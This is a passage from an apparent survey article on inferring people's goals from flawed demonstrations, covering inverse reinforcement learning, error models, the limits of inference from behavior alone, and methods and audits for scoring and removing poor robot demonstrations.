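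Alanqary and colleagues went further by separating short-sighted plans, unintended actions and briefly confused goals. The first two correspond roughly to mistakes and slips. In their example of a confused goal, a player spelling "pear" with lettered blocks builds "paer" and then corrects it. People and the full model still inferred that the goal was "pear", while the noisily rational model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across the recordings, the full model's estimates correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze game and 0.86 in the spelling game.

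The length of a detour helps to separate slips from mistakes. Someone who takes one step out of the house before turning back for her keys has probably slipped. If she gets as far as the bus stop, her plan was more likely wrong. By this standard, the brief visit to Travel looks like a slip. However, the people in this study were much better at inferring goals than at naming errors, so an observer may recover the goal without being able to say which kind of error occurred. Participants noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the flawed maze recordings and 70% of the flawed spelling ones, but correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time.

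Kim and colleagues tested a model of limited foresight on data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their method lets the number of steps a person looks ahead vary with the situation. It predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method. Plain behavior cloning predicted more (68.9% and 79.4%), but it doesn't infer a reward function.

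The richer error model predicted people's behavior better, but the two methods inferred fairly similar rewards. Those rewards correlated at about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, not much below the agreement between repeated runs of one method. So the richer model mainly improved the account of how people act on their goals.

### When errors reveal more than perfect behavior

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show that an irrational demonstrator is often easier to learn from than a flawless one, if the learner knows how the demonstrator departs from rationality. A wrong assumption about this can be worse than no inference at all. They started from the standard equation for the value of a situation, which combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes next. By changing its parts one at a time, they simulated people who were, for example,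 noisy, short-sighted, overoptimistic or convinced that they could control chance events.

In 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, the learner observed up to 30 steps of behavior and knew the exact type and degree of irrationality. For every type except a bias in how people perceive gains and losses, some degree of irrationality allowed better inference than rational behavior did.

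A driving simulation shows why. A driver has to merge into traffic, and the learner considers four possible goals he might have. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whichever goal he has, so the learner finds out almost nothing about his goal. A driver who plans only three steps ahead does the same unless he cares a lot about speed. In that case he goes off the road to overtake, and the learner can infer from this mistake that speed matters to him. The learner's information gain was 0.696 for the short-sighted driver and 0.004 for the far-sighted one, out of a possible 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4).

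Random noise can be informative too. If the employee always clicked Claims when she wanted to file a claim, a learner would know that she preferred it, but not by how much. If she clicks Claims 88% of the time and the learner knows that β is 2, the learner can calculate that the difference in value is 1. Chan and colleagues prove that, in some cases, noisily rational choices completely identify a reward function that rational choices reveal nothing about.

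This argument depends on the noise following the formula. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a demonstrator who is still finding out what she likes, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If the observer can assume only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero, it can learn which option is best for her by predicting that she will prefer whatever she chose last. But they prove that, under this assumption alone, no method is guaranteed to learn how much she values each option. If her choices are noisily rational and her own estimates become accurate, the observer can recover those values from how often she picks each option, as long as it knows β and the sum of the values.

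Chan and colleagues used simulated people whose biases the learner knew exactly, and they present their work as an analysis rather than a practical method. Their results therefore don't mean that engineers should look for careless demonstrators.

### Learning the deviations from earlier recordings

A learner can infer a person's habits from recordings in which her goal is known, without an error model specified in advance. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate imitation policy for each possible goal. When a new recording begins, it measures how closely each policy predicts the actions so far and chooses the goal whose policy matches best.

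They illustrate this with someone who walks either to a grocery store in the northeast or to work in the southeast. Going east first is efficient for both, but on her way to the store she prefers to go north first, through a park. If she sets off east, a system that assumes she always walks efficiently can't determine where she is going. A system that has learned her habit infers that she is probably going to work.

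A grid version of this problem had two goals, with seven recordings for each used for training and three for testing. After seeing the first 20% to 40% of a new route, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly. A comparison system that had learned efficient routes by trial and error scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In another test, the simulated walker made pointless turns before each move. With six possible goals and 30% of the route visible, the version of GRAIL based on behavior cloning scored 0.84, compared with 0.57 for the comparison system. When the behavior was optimal and there were only two goals, the comparison system did slightly better.

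The preference for the park isn't an error, because that route is just as short. But for recognizing a goal, it doesn't matter whether a regular deviation is deliberate. If employees who file claims usually click Travel first, and those who book travel use a direct link, a click on Travel is evidence that the employee wants to file a claim. Under the plain formula, the click would be evidence against this.

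GRAIL needs a list of possible goals and example recordings for each one. Elhadad and colleagues tested it only in simulation, with biases they had designed. An office could label old recordings by what each employee eventually submitted, and the learner could get the general goal from those labels. It couldn't use them to determine whether an employee chose Miscellaneous on purpose or because of a false belief, since a policy trained on her recordings predicts the same click in both cases.

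## What behavior alone cannot settle

Recorded behavior alone can't explain the employee's choice of Miscellaneous. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. Even if a learner knows how the environment works and what a person would do in every situation, and so can predict her perfectly, it can't infer from her behavior alone what she wants.

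### Planners and rewards

The proof describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything about how she pursues her goals, including habits, false beliefs, forgetfulness and anything else an error model would describe. A pair explains her policy π if p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner returns π when given that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. A learner that allows every possible planner therefore can't rule out any reward function from behavior alone.

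Not knowing the demonstrator's planner is a worse problem than the familiar one that several reward functions can share an optimal policy. If the demonstrator is flawless, observing her in enough different environments can largely resolve the familiar ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments can make a learned reward function usable elsewhere even if the learner hasn't fully identified it. But if the planner is unknown, a planner that ignores its reward function can fit her behavior in any number of environments.

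Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" explanations that fit every policy. The table applies them to the expense claim, where the employee typed 118.40 instead of the receipt's 181.40.

| Planner | Reward function | Why she typed 118.40 | How a learner would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: behaves the same way whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She would type it whatever she wanted | It could do anything, since nothing matters to her |
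| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for exactly what she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wanted to type 118.40 | It would copy every step |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | She hated typing it and always picks the worst option | It would avoid every step she took |

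A sensible explanation is that she wants to be repaid in full and to follow the rules, but she sometimes swaps digits, believes in a nonexistent rule, and may forget a receipt. All four explanations predict the same eight steps. With the greedy pair, the recording contains no errors, so the learner becomes the literal copier. With the anti-greedy pair, every step is an error, including opening the finance site.

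### Why simpler explanations are no better

A natural response is that the sensible explanation is simpler than these contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that explains her policy contains enough information to reproduce it, because one can run the planner on the reward function. No such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
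2. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and a short addition. The greedy pair, for example, needs a search for the highest-scoring action and a rule that gives a score of 1 to whatever she would do.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

The sensible pair probably takes more bits to describe than the greedy pair, because it has to specify how often she swaps digits, what she believes about each rule, and which of her choices count as errors. Suppose the difference is 50 bits, a number invented for illustration. A learner that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would start with odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 against the sensible pair. No recording would change those odds, because both pairs predict exactly the same behavior.

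Preferring the simpler explanation also doesn't separate a sensible pair from its opposite. If (p, R) explains her behavior, so does (−p, −R), which describes a person with the opposite goals who pursues them in the opposite way. The second pair is almost as simple as the first, since its description adds only two minus signs.

Part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. With a limit on the length of those programs, they can prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible. Which languages count as reasonable is an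 open question, but a language designed to favor the true pair would still rely on an assumption about people, hidden in its choice of basic terms.

The claim that the sensible pair is more complex is a conjecture, supported by how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include that difference.

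Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent planner is still among the simplest, since it just runs her policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but an explanation that is indifferent in half of her situations and greedy in the rest could still meet that requirement.

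### What people assume about each other

Nobody would conclude that the employee hates everything she does. People routinely judge what others want and when others make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as approximately rational behavior and which goals are likely.

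Some normative assumptions are easy to identify. People usually assume that others act reasonably given their goals, that hardly anyone wants to be underpaid, and that irrelevant digits shouldn't affect a price. The noisily rational formula is also a normative assumption, since it treats the actions a person takes most often as the ones she values most.

People only partly agree on how to interpret behavior. Studies cited by Armstrong and Mindermann found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People have also disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

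The realistic danger for a computer-use agent is choosing between two plausible explanations, such as that the demonstrator prefers the Miscellaneous category or that they misunderstand the rules. Assuming that people are generally reasonable doesn't settle the question, because both explanations fit that assumption. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the related problem for beliefs and finds that an agent's model of the world can be only partly inferred from its behavior.

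Examining how someone decides can sometimes settle what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money, or to flatter her opponent by letting him win. If she is a program that estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If the program instead estimates her chances from the opponent's confident manner and calls when they are poor, she wants to lose. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the program's variables stand for, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

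### Unlimited data and the error model

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner had to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem and considered it wide open.

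Christiano's reason is that accuracy, the usual standard for a model, stops being useful here. A perfectly accurate model of the employee also types 118.40. To do better than she does, a learner must know which parts of her behavior to discard, and that information comes from the error model. He writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." A learner can't get that information by improving its predictions, because predictions don't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

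Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Designing a city doesn't qualify. The exception probably covers most steps of an expense claim, but not the false belief behind step 6.

### An attempt to learn biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner can learn about a person's planner from only weak assumptions. They assumed that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. This still allows the mirror-image explanation, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward function for some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

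One method uses tasks with known rewards to train a neural network to predict the demonstrator's behavior from the reward function. It then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain her behavior on the remaining tasks. A second method, which doesn't require known rewards, first trains the network to imitate a flawless planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

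The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents on random 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged risks, and half also chose noisily. Each method received 8,000 examples of behavior, and in the first version the rewards were known for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward those plans earned.

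Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. On average, the method with known rewards earned 89.5% and the method that assumed near-optimal behavior earned 86.4%. The same kind of network earned 79.7% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% when it assumed perfect rationality.

However, the neural network was a poor planner. An exact planner that assumed perfect rationality beat both learning methods for all six demonstrators without random noise, even though five of them were biased. It failed badly with some of the noisy demonstrators, earning only 8.7% for two of them. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners would need some knowledge of human biases as well as data, at least until neural planners improved.

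When they left out the initial training on flawless behavior, the resulting model predicted 72.4% of the flawless demonstrator's actions on new grids, more than any other method. But planning with the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted just 25.7% of the same actions, partly because several actions were often equally good, yet planning with its inferred rewards earned 98.1%. The model that best predicted behavior was nearly useless for inferring goals, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

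*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops the planner and trains a model to infer rewards directly from behavior, using tasks whose rewards are known. It reports nearly the best possible performance on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. This is consistent with the theorem because the known rewards supply information that behavior alone lacks. The method also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. An office could train the model on practice claims, but if employees take more care with those than with real claims, the model would learn the wrong relation between behavior and goals.

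### The cost of a slightly wrong error model

Any practical learner has to assume an error model that will be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which wrong assumptions are harmless if the learner has unlimited data. A learner that assumes noisy rationality still finds a reward function with the right optimal policy, as long as the demonstrator takes the best actions more often than any others. An employee who clicks Claims 88% of the time on the front page meets this condition, but one who mistakenly clicks Travel 90% of the time out of habit does not.

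They also found that a wrong value of β, the measure of how reliably she picks the better action, only rescales the inferred rewards and doesn't change the ranking of policies. This result doesn't apply to the finance site example, where a β of 5 made the learner far too confident in the wrong goal. The learner there had only three clicks and two possible goals with fixed values, so it couldn't rescale the rewards.

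Small errors in other parameters can matter more. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite order. Almost any two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They proved that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how strongly a person discounts later rewards, or about what her actions lead to, the reward function it infers is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

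In an example adapted from theirs, the employee has filled in the form and can either submit it at once or save a draft first. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value. Suppose any reward function is changed by adding 900 for saving the draft and subtracting 1,000 for submitting afterward. The changes cancel out (900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0), so the learner can't distinguish the new reward function from the old one. But if the employee's real discount factor is 0.89, the changes add 10 in favor of saving a draft, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. With larger numbers, an even smaller difference between the factors could have the same effect.

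Skalse and Abate also proved that no continuous model of behavior, including noisy rationality, can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward whenever its predictions are almost right. For example, someone who very slightly prefers Claims and someone who very slightly prefers Travel have opposite goals but behave almost identically, choosing each option with a probability near 50%. A tiny error in the model can therefore lead to inferring the opposite preference.

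In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also constructed a bad case. For tasks with continuous actions and any set of recordings, a demonstrator can be as close as one likes to the assumed model while the reward inferred from her recordings is badly wrong. Her behavior differs from the model only at the exact actions in the recordings. In their example, one particular reward function makes her a billion times more likely to choose an action in a tiny interval around the recorded one. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in this way.

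Their main result is more encouraging:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the person's behavior is from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations she encounters, and c measures how sharply the probabilities of her actions change with the reward parameters. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. If this condition holds, halving D halves the maximum error.

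Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated grids and on Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They trained a clone to imitate ten people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the learner's model of the player moved from near-perfect play toward the clone's behavior, the learner's estimate of the intended landing spot improved, with no sudden failures. The test was mild because the learner had to infer only one number, the pad's horizontal position.

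The two groups of results are compatible because they concern different questions. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every reward function, so one bad pair rules it out. Hong and colleagues bound the average error in cases that meet their conditions. They also assume that one reward function fits the recordings best, which excludes the draft example, where two fit equally well.

They also measure error differently. A slight preference for Claims and a slight preference for Travel have almost the same parameters, so Hong and colleagues would count mistaking one for the other as a small error, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible error. Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues' measure and the assumption of a single best reward function, and point out that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that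 it fails in a simple navigation problem.

A learner is fairly safe if it chooses among a few goals that lead to clearly different behavior. Restricting the possible rewards can also remove the problem with discounting. Skalse and Abate note that if only one transition earns a reward, such as the final submission of a correct claim, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. A learner that allows any reward function lacks these protections and may infer the wrong reward without any sign of error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that under a wrong behavior model, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

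*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for one kind of wrong model. It considers a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the objective, so that a reward function close to the true one explains her behavior in every environment. The learned reward function then works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator does. This is useful for imitation, but it preserves her error. If she wrongly believes that the company wants claims filed under Miscellaneous, the learned reward function will favor that category too.

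### Information that breaks the tie

To separate a demonstrator's errors from their goals, a learner needs information beyond the recorded behavior and an assumption about how that information relates to what the demonstrator wants.

The most direct evidence beyond behavior is a stated goal. If the employee writes "get my 181.40 back" before she starts, the learner can identify 118.40 as an error, but only by assuming that she means what she writes and knows what she wants. That assumption is usually safe for an expense claim but less so for broad questions about values, where even the order of the questions can affect people's answers. A general statement may also leave the details open. For example, "file my claim correctly" doesn't specify which category is correct.

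Outcomes can expose errors that the employee never noticed. If the finance department rejects the claim because of its category, a learner that assumes she wanted it accepted can infer that step 6 was probably based on a false belief. Acceptance is weaker evidence that she made no errors, because the department might pay a claim for 118.40 without checking it.

A correction, such as a later change from 118.40 to 181.40, is also behavior, so the degenerate pairs can explain it too. It becomes evidence of an error only if the learner assumes that the demonstrator's later choice reflects her goal better than her earlier one. This assumption is plausible if she has just rechecked the receipt, but less so if a colleague talked her into the change.

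Comparing several demonstrators helps tell errors from intended behavior if they share a goal and make different errors, because a step that most of them take is then probably part of the task. The comparison can't identify errors caused by a false belief they all share.

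## Scoring demonstrations and removing the bad ones

A learner can reduce the effect of errors without inferring the demonstrator's goal. It scores each recording for quality, discards the lowest-scoring ones and trains on the rest. Roboticists call this curation. The score only needs to be lower on average for recordings that contain errors. It can't rely on whether the demonstrator completed the task, because many datasets don't record this or contain only successful attempts.

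### Six operators of different skill

Much of this research uses robomimic, a collection of recordings that Mandlekar and colleagues published in 2021. Six people steered simulated robot arms remotely, and each recorded 50 successful demonstrations per task. Two of them were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

Plain behavior cloning did much better when trained on the experienced pair's recordings than on the inexperienced pair's, both at moving a can and at fitting a nut onto a rod. When trained on the adequate pair's recordings, it succeeded 72.0% of the time on the can task but only 27.3% on the nut task, not much better than the 22.0% it achieved with the inexperienced pair's.

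Poorer recordings can harm one learner and help another, so poor quality alone doesn't justify removing them. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the inexperienced pair's 100 recordings to the experienced pair's 100, plain cloning fell from 58.7% to 46.7% on the nut task, while the version with a memory of recent steps rose from 66.0% to 73.3%.

The skill labels are also a rough measure of demonstration quality, because they describe the operator rather than the individual recording. A careful attempt by a beginner still counts as "worse".

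### Smoothness, and the length of the recording

Skilled movements tend to be smooth, so many scores measure smoothness. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) uses two. Spectral arc length takes the speed of the robot's hand over time, splits it into frequencies and measures the length of the resulting curve. A single confident reach consists mostly of low frequencies and gives a short curve, while tremor and hesitation make the curve longer. Trajectory-envelope distance measures how far the recorded path strays from a smoothed copy of itself. It treats the stretches between grasps and releases separately, so the abrupt change at a grasp doesn't count as an error.

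On a two-armed task from robomimic, a policy trained on the 50 recordings with the best spectral arc length succeeded in 55% of runs, compared with 39% for a policy trained on all 300. In a block-pushing task, a real robot trained on the 100 recordings with the best envelope distance succeeded in 88% of 25 trials. Training on all 200 recordings gave a success rate of 68%, and training on random sets of 100 gave an average of 59%.

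Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, add up the power of the hand's position signal across all frequencies and treat a high total as a sign of jerky corrections. They asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave. After the researchers discarded the worst-scoring 40% of each person's recordings, the average success rate rose from 15% to 38%.

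That score doesn't measure jerkiness, however. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, show that it simplifies to

W = T² × (average squared distance of the hand from the origin),

where T is the number of samples in the recording. Shuffling the positions into a random order would turn a smooth movement into wild jumps and leave W unchanged. Because the average squared distance hardly varies between recordings of one task, W ranks them almost exactly by length. On the nut task, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.999.

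In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) found a similar problem with spectral arc length on the can task. The usual measure of such a score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good recording above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower figure means the score tends to rank bad recordings higher. Spectral arc length separated experienced from inexperienced operators with an AUROC of 0.952, but recording length alone reached 0.957. Among 40 recordings of similar length, the AUROC of spectral arc length fell to 0.628, while that of average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose from 0.584 to 0.896. Only seven of those 40 recordings came from inexperienced operators, but the nut task showed the same pattern.

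Length is a somewhat useful signal, since missed grasps and retries take time. Xu and colleagues trained policies on the shortest half of the nut recordings and got 76.5% success, compared with 70.7% for a random half. But favoring short recordings also penalizes people who work slowly and correctly, or who test their grip.

Bassi also tested the scores on 3,900 machine-generated attempts at the can task, all exactly 150 steps long, of which 18.4% succeeded. Jerk still separated successes from failures to some extent (0.706). Spectral arc length was slightly worse than guessing (0.454), and failures tended to get better envelope distance scores than successes (0.376). In failed attempts, the arm tended to hover with small movements, which a smooth curve can follow closely. A successful grasp needs larger movements, which the curve follows less well. Policies trained on the recordings with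 the best envelope distance succeeded in 24% of runs, compared with 36% for policies trained on a random selection of the same size. Kulkarni and colleagues designed their scores only for collections of successful attempts, so this test goes beyond what they proposed, but it does show that a failed attempt can produce a smooth recording.

Scoring a demonstration right after it is recorded can also be useful, because an operator who hears about an error immediately can record the task again. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Siemens that measures jerk, stalls and needless opening and closing of the gripper after each attempt, and turns the results into written advice. In a pilot with three novices, the one who received the advice improved fastest, but one person is very little evidence.

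### Progress toward the end of the task

*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) looks for stretches of a recording in which the robot makes little progress. A model is trained to estimate, from two images, how much time usually passes between them in a demonstration of the task. The score for a two-second stretch is the actual time minus the estimate, so higher scores are worse. If the robot takes two seconds to do what normally takes half a second, the score is 1.5. The method combines each stretch's score with the average for the whole recording, removes the worst parts, and also removes near-duplicates.

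Compared with training on all the data, the method raised the success rate by 5.4 percentage points on robomimic and 8.1 on a large collection of real robot recordings from many laboratories. The gain was 32.9 points on a collection that mixed a robot's own attempts with human corrections, where good and bad stretches are often next to each other. The researchers inspected what the method had flagged and found mainly slow movement, failed grasps or drops, and pauses.

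The method assumes that most of the data is good and that progress is steady. Zhang and colleagues point out that progress isn't steady when someone stirs food or waits for it to cook. On the expense claim, saving a draft brings the form no closer to submission, so a progress score could count it as wasted time. The score could also miss a typo such as 118.40 for 181.40, because the wrong amount advances the form as much as the right one.

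### Bedi's audit of seven scores

Most of these studies test a new score on data its inventors chose. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, compared seven existing kinds of score on recordings with known errors. The recordings came from a scripted program with perfect information that picked up an object in a simple simulator and carried it to a goal. Bedi then altered 40% of the recordings and computed the scores without labels showing which ones had been altered.

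In one experiment the alterations were mostly subtle: shaky actions, a tremor, a small detour, or an early end to the recording. In the other, the gripper opened while the arm was carrying the object, so the arm dropped it. Bedi measured how well each score detected the altered recordings, then trained one policy per score on the recordings that scored best. Every policy learned from 150 recordings, so the amount of data couldn't affect the comparison.

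The isolation forest score comes from splitting the data repeatedly at random values and counting how many splits it takes to separate one recording from the rest. Unusual recordings take fewer splits. Here, the isolation forest used only summaries of the actions. The nearest-neighbor score measures how far a recording is from the ones most like it, and this comparison includes the states the demonstration passed through.

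| Score | What it prefers | AUROC, subtle | AUROC, early release | Policy success, subtle | Policy success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Typical actions | 0.97 | 0.54 | 71.3% | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbors | Recordings close to similar ones | 0.87 | 0.86 | not reported | 48.0% |
| Trajectory alignment | States close to the overall pattern | 0.53 | 0.76 | not reported | 37.3% |
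| Length | Based on duration | 0.63 | 0.50 | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | Short spectral arc | 0.48 | 0.24 | 70.0% | 27.3% |
| Entropy | Varied actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 41.3% | 30.7% |
| Ensemble | Several action measures combined | 0.00 | 0.29 | 56.0% | 32.0% |
| No removal | | | | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Perfect labels | | | | 72.0% | 62.7% |

The isolation forest was the best detector of subtle errors but performed close to chance on the early release. An early release changes one command during one phase, so a summary of the actions looks normal. The two scores that used the states detected it, but only the nearest-neighbor score clearly improved the policy, from 36.0% to 48.0%. Bedi calls this a third of the gap to perfect labels, though by these figures it is about 45%. Trajectory alignment detected the error nearly as well but barely improved the policy. Bedi suggests that comparing each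 recording with the whole collection, 40% of which was faulty, diluted the signal.

Entropy got the subtle errors exactly backwards. It treats varied actions as a sign of quality, and tremor makes actions more varied.

The policy results are much less certain than the detection results. Bedi trained each policy only three times and tested each one in 50 runs. Smoothness detected subtle errors no better than guessing, yet the policies trained after using it to remove demonstrations reached 70.0%, which may be luck. For the early-release error, some policies did worse than with no removal, but those differences were also within the range of chance. The simulator is simple and doesn't model contact realistically, the audit covers one task and one type of policy, and no human made any of the errors. Bedi also chose the early release because it would barely show in the actions, which partly explains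 why the action-based scores failed. The more informative result is that detecting this error reasonably well did little to improve the policy.

Bassi describes a follow-up by Bedi, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), in which five of seven scores detected added errors almost perfectly by measuring the length of the recording. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) tested whether choosing a different score for each phase of a task would do better. This approach was the worst of the strategies compared on two of the three tasks, and it wasn't the best on any.

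### Why wobble averages out and a wrong action doesn't

Bedi attributes the difference between the two experiments to the way behavior cloning averages many recordings. Suppose the right movement at some moment is 10 mm to the left, and each demonstrator misses it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The average of n recordings is then typically off by 4/√n mm, which is 0.8 mm for 25 recordings and 0.4 mm for 100. A policy trained on squared error learns this average, so its aim can be steadier than any one demonstrator's.

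Kulkarni and colleagues write the same point as a split of the training loss:

average squared error = (policy's action − average demonstrated action)² + variance of the demonstrated actions,

with both terms averaged over states. Training can reduce only the first term. Random wobble adds to the second and leaves the target where it was.

An error that many demonstrators share shifts the action a policy learns. Suppose a closed gripper is recorded as 1 and an open one as 0, and 40% of demonstrators mistakenly open it at the same point on the way to the goal. The average command at that point is 0.6, whether there are 100 recordings or 100,000. A policy that learns the probability of each action instead of the average will drop the object in 40% of its runs, just as the clone of the office employees clicked Travel one time in ten.

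Averaging isn't free, though. With 150 recordings and 40% of them altered, the subtle errors still cost Bedi's policies about 17 points, and one of those errors, cutting the recording short, isn't random wobble at all. Removing noisy recordings lowers the variance but leaves fewer examples to learn from. Kulkarni and colleagues approximate the total error after keeping k recordings as

variance(k) + C·d / (kT),

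where T is the number of steps per recording, d the complexity of the policy and C a constant. The first term falls as a user discards more of the noisy recordings, and the second rises. Discarding pays while the first changes faster, which is more likely when the recordings are very uneven or very numerous.

Shaky movements and scattered slips are the easiest human errors to detect, and also the ones that extra data helps with most. Averaging doesn't remove a rule-based mistake that many people share, and scoring recordings by how unusual they are doesn't catch it, because the mistake looks normal.

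### Comparing with trusted examples

One way to detect a common error is to give the learner a few recordings that are known to be good. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, ask how far training on a given step would help the policy predict those trusted recordings. Each step has a gradient, the direction in which learning from it would push the network's parameters. If g(s, a) is that gradient scaled to length 1, the score is

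score(s, a) = max over trusted steps (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a).

A step scores highly if it pushes the network in the same direction as some trusted step. The method averages the scores over each recording and keeps those with the highest averages.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 100 successful attempts at the can task and 100 in which the operator threw the can outside the bin. With ten trusted recordings, 99.4% of the steps the method kept came from successful attempts, and the resulting policy succeeded in 99.2% of runs, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. On a real robot grasping a banana, the policy succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method.

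These failures were much more obvious than a wrong expense category. In both tests, the researchers kept as many recordings as there were successes, and an ordinary user wouldn't know that number. The method also depends entirely on whoever picks the trusted examples. If that person shares the false belief about Miscellaneous, recordings that reflect it will score higher.

### Measuring the effect on the trained policy

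Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, score a demonstration by what it does to the policy's success. They train a policy on everything, let it attempt the task, and give each run a result of +1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate how strongly each demonstration encouraged the actions in each run. Roughly,

score of a demonstration = average over runs of (result × encouragement of that run's actions).

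A demonstration that made failed actions more likely gets a low score, however skillful it looks. The method needs no outcome labels for the demonstrations, but someone has to judge the trial runs, which numbered 100 per task in simulation and 25 on a real robot. In principle, the method can detect any error that makes the task fail, including one that every demonstrator makes. However, removing demonstrations can't supply the right action if none of them contains it.

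On robomimic, another scoring method selected demonstrations from more skilled operators than CUPID did, but policies trained on CUPID's selection performed as well or better. On a real robot, CUPID improved the success rate for tying a figure-eight knot around a cleat by 38%.

Other groups have had less success with CUPID. Sojib and colleagues used it to remove half the demonstrations from each of four datasets, then trained policies on the rest, using both camera images and numerical state readings. The average success rate was 53%, compared with 58% when nothing was removed. Xu and colleagues used their own version to rank demonstrations of the nut task with three separately trained policies. The three rankings agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.31. Training on the best half by the combined ranking gave a success rate of 77.2%, compared with 70.7% for a random half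 and 79.7% for the full set. Once they allowed for the number of comparisons, the difference between the two halves could be due to chance.

In Xu and colleagues' main comparisons, no selection by any score beat the full set by more than chance could explain, though they couldn't rule out gains of a few points. They also show that an apparent gain can depend on how the policies are tested. Keeping the shortest 75% of the nut recordings first seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. After they changed which saved version of each policy they tested, the number of test runs and the random seed for testing, the result for the same three training runs was a fall from 80.5% to 79.5%.

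### Losing correct but unusual demonstrations

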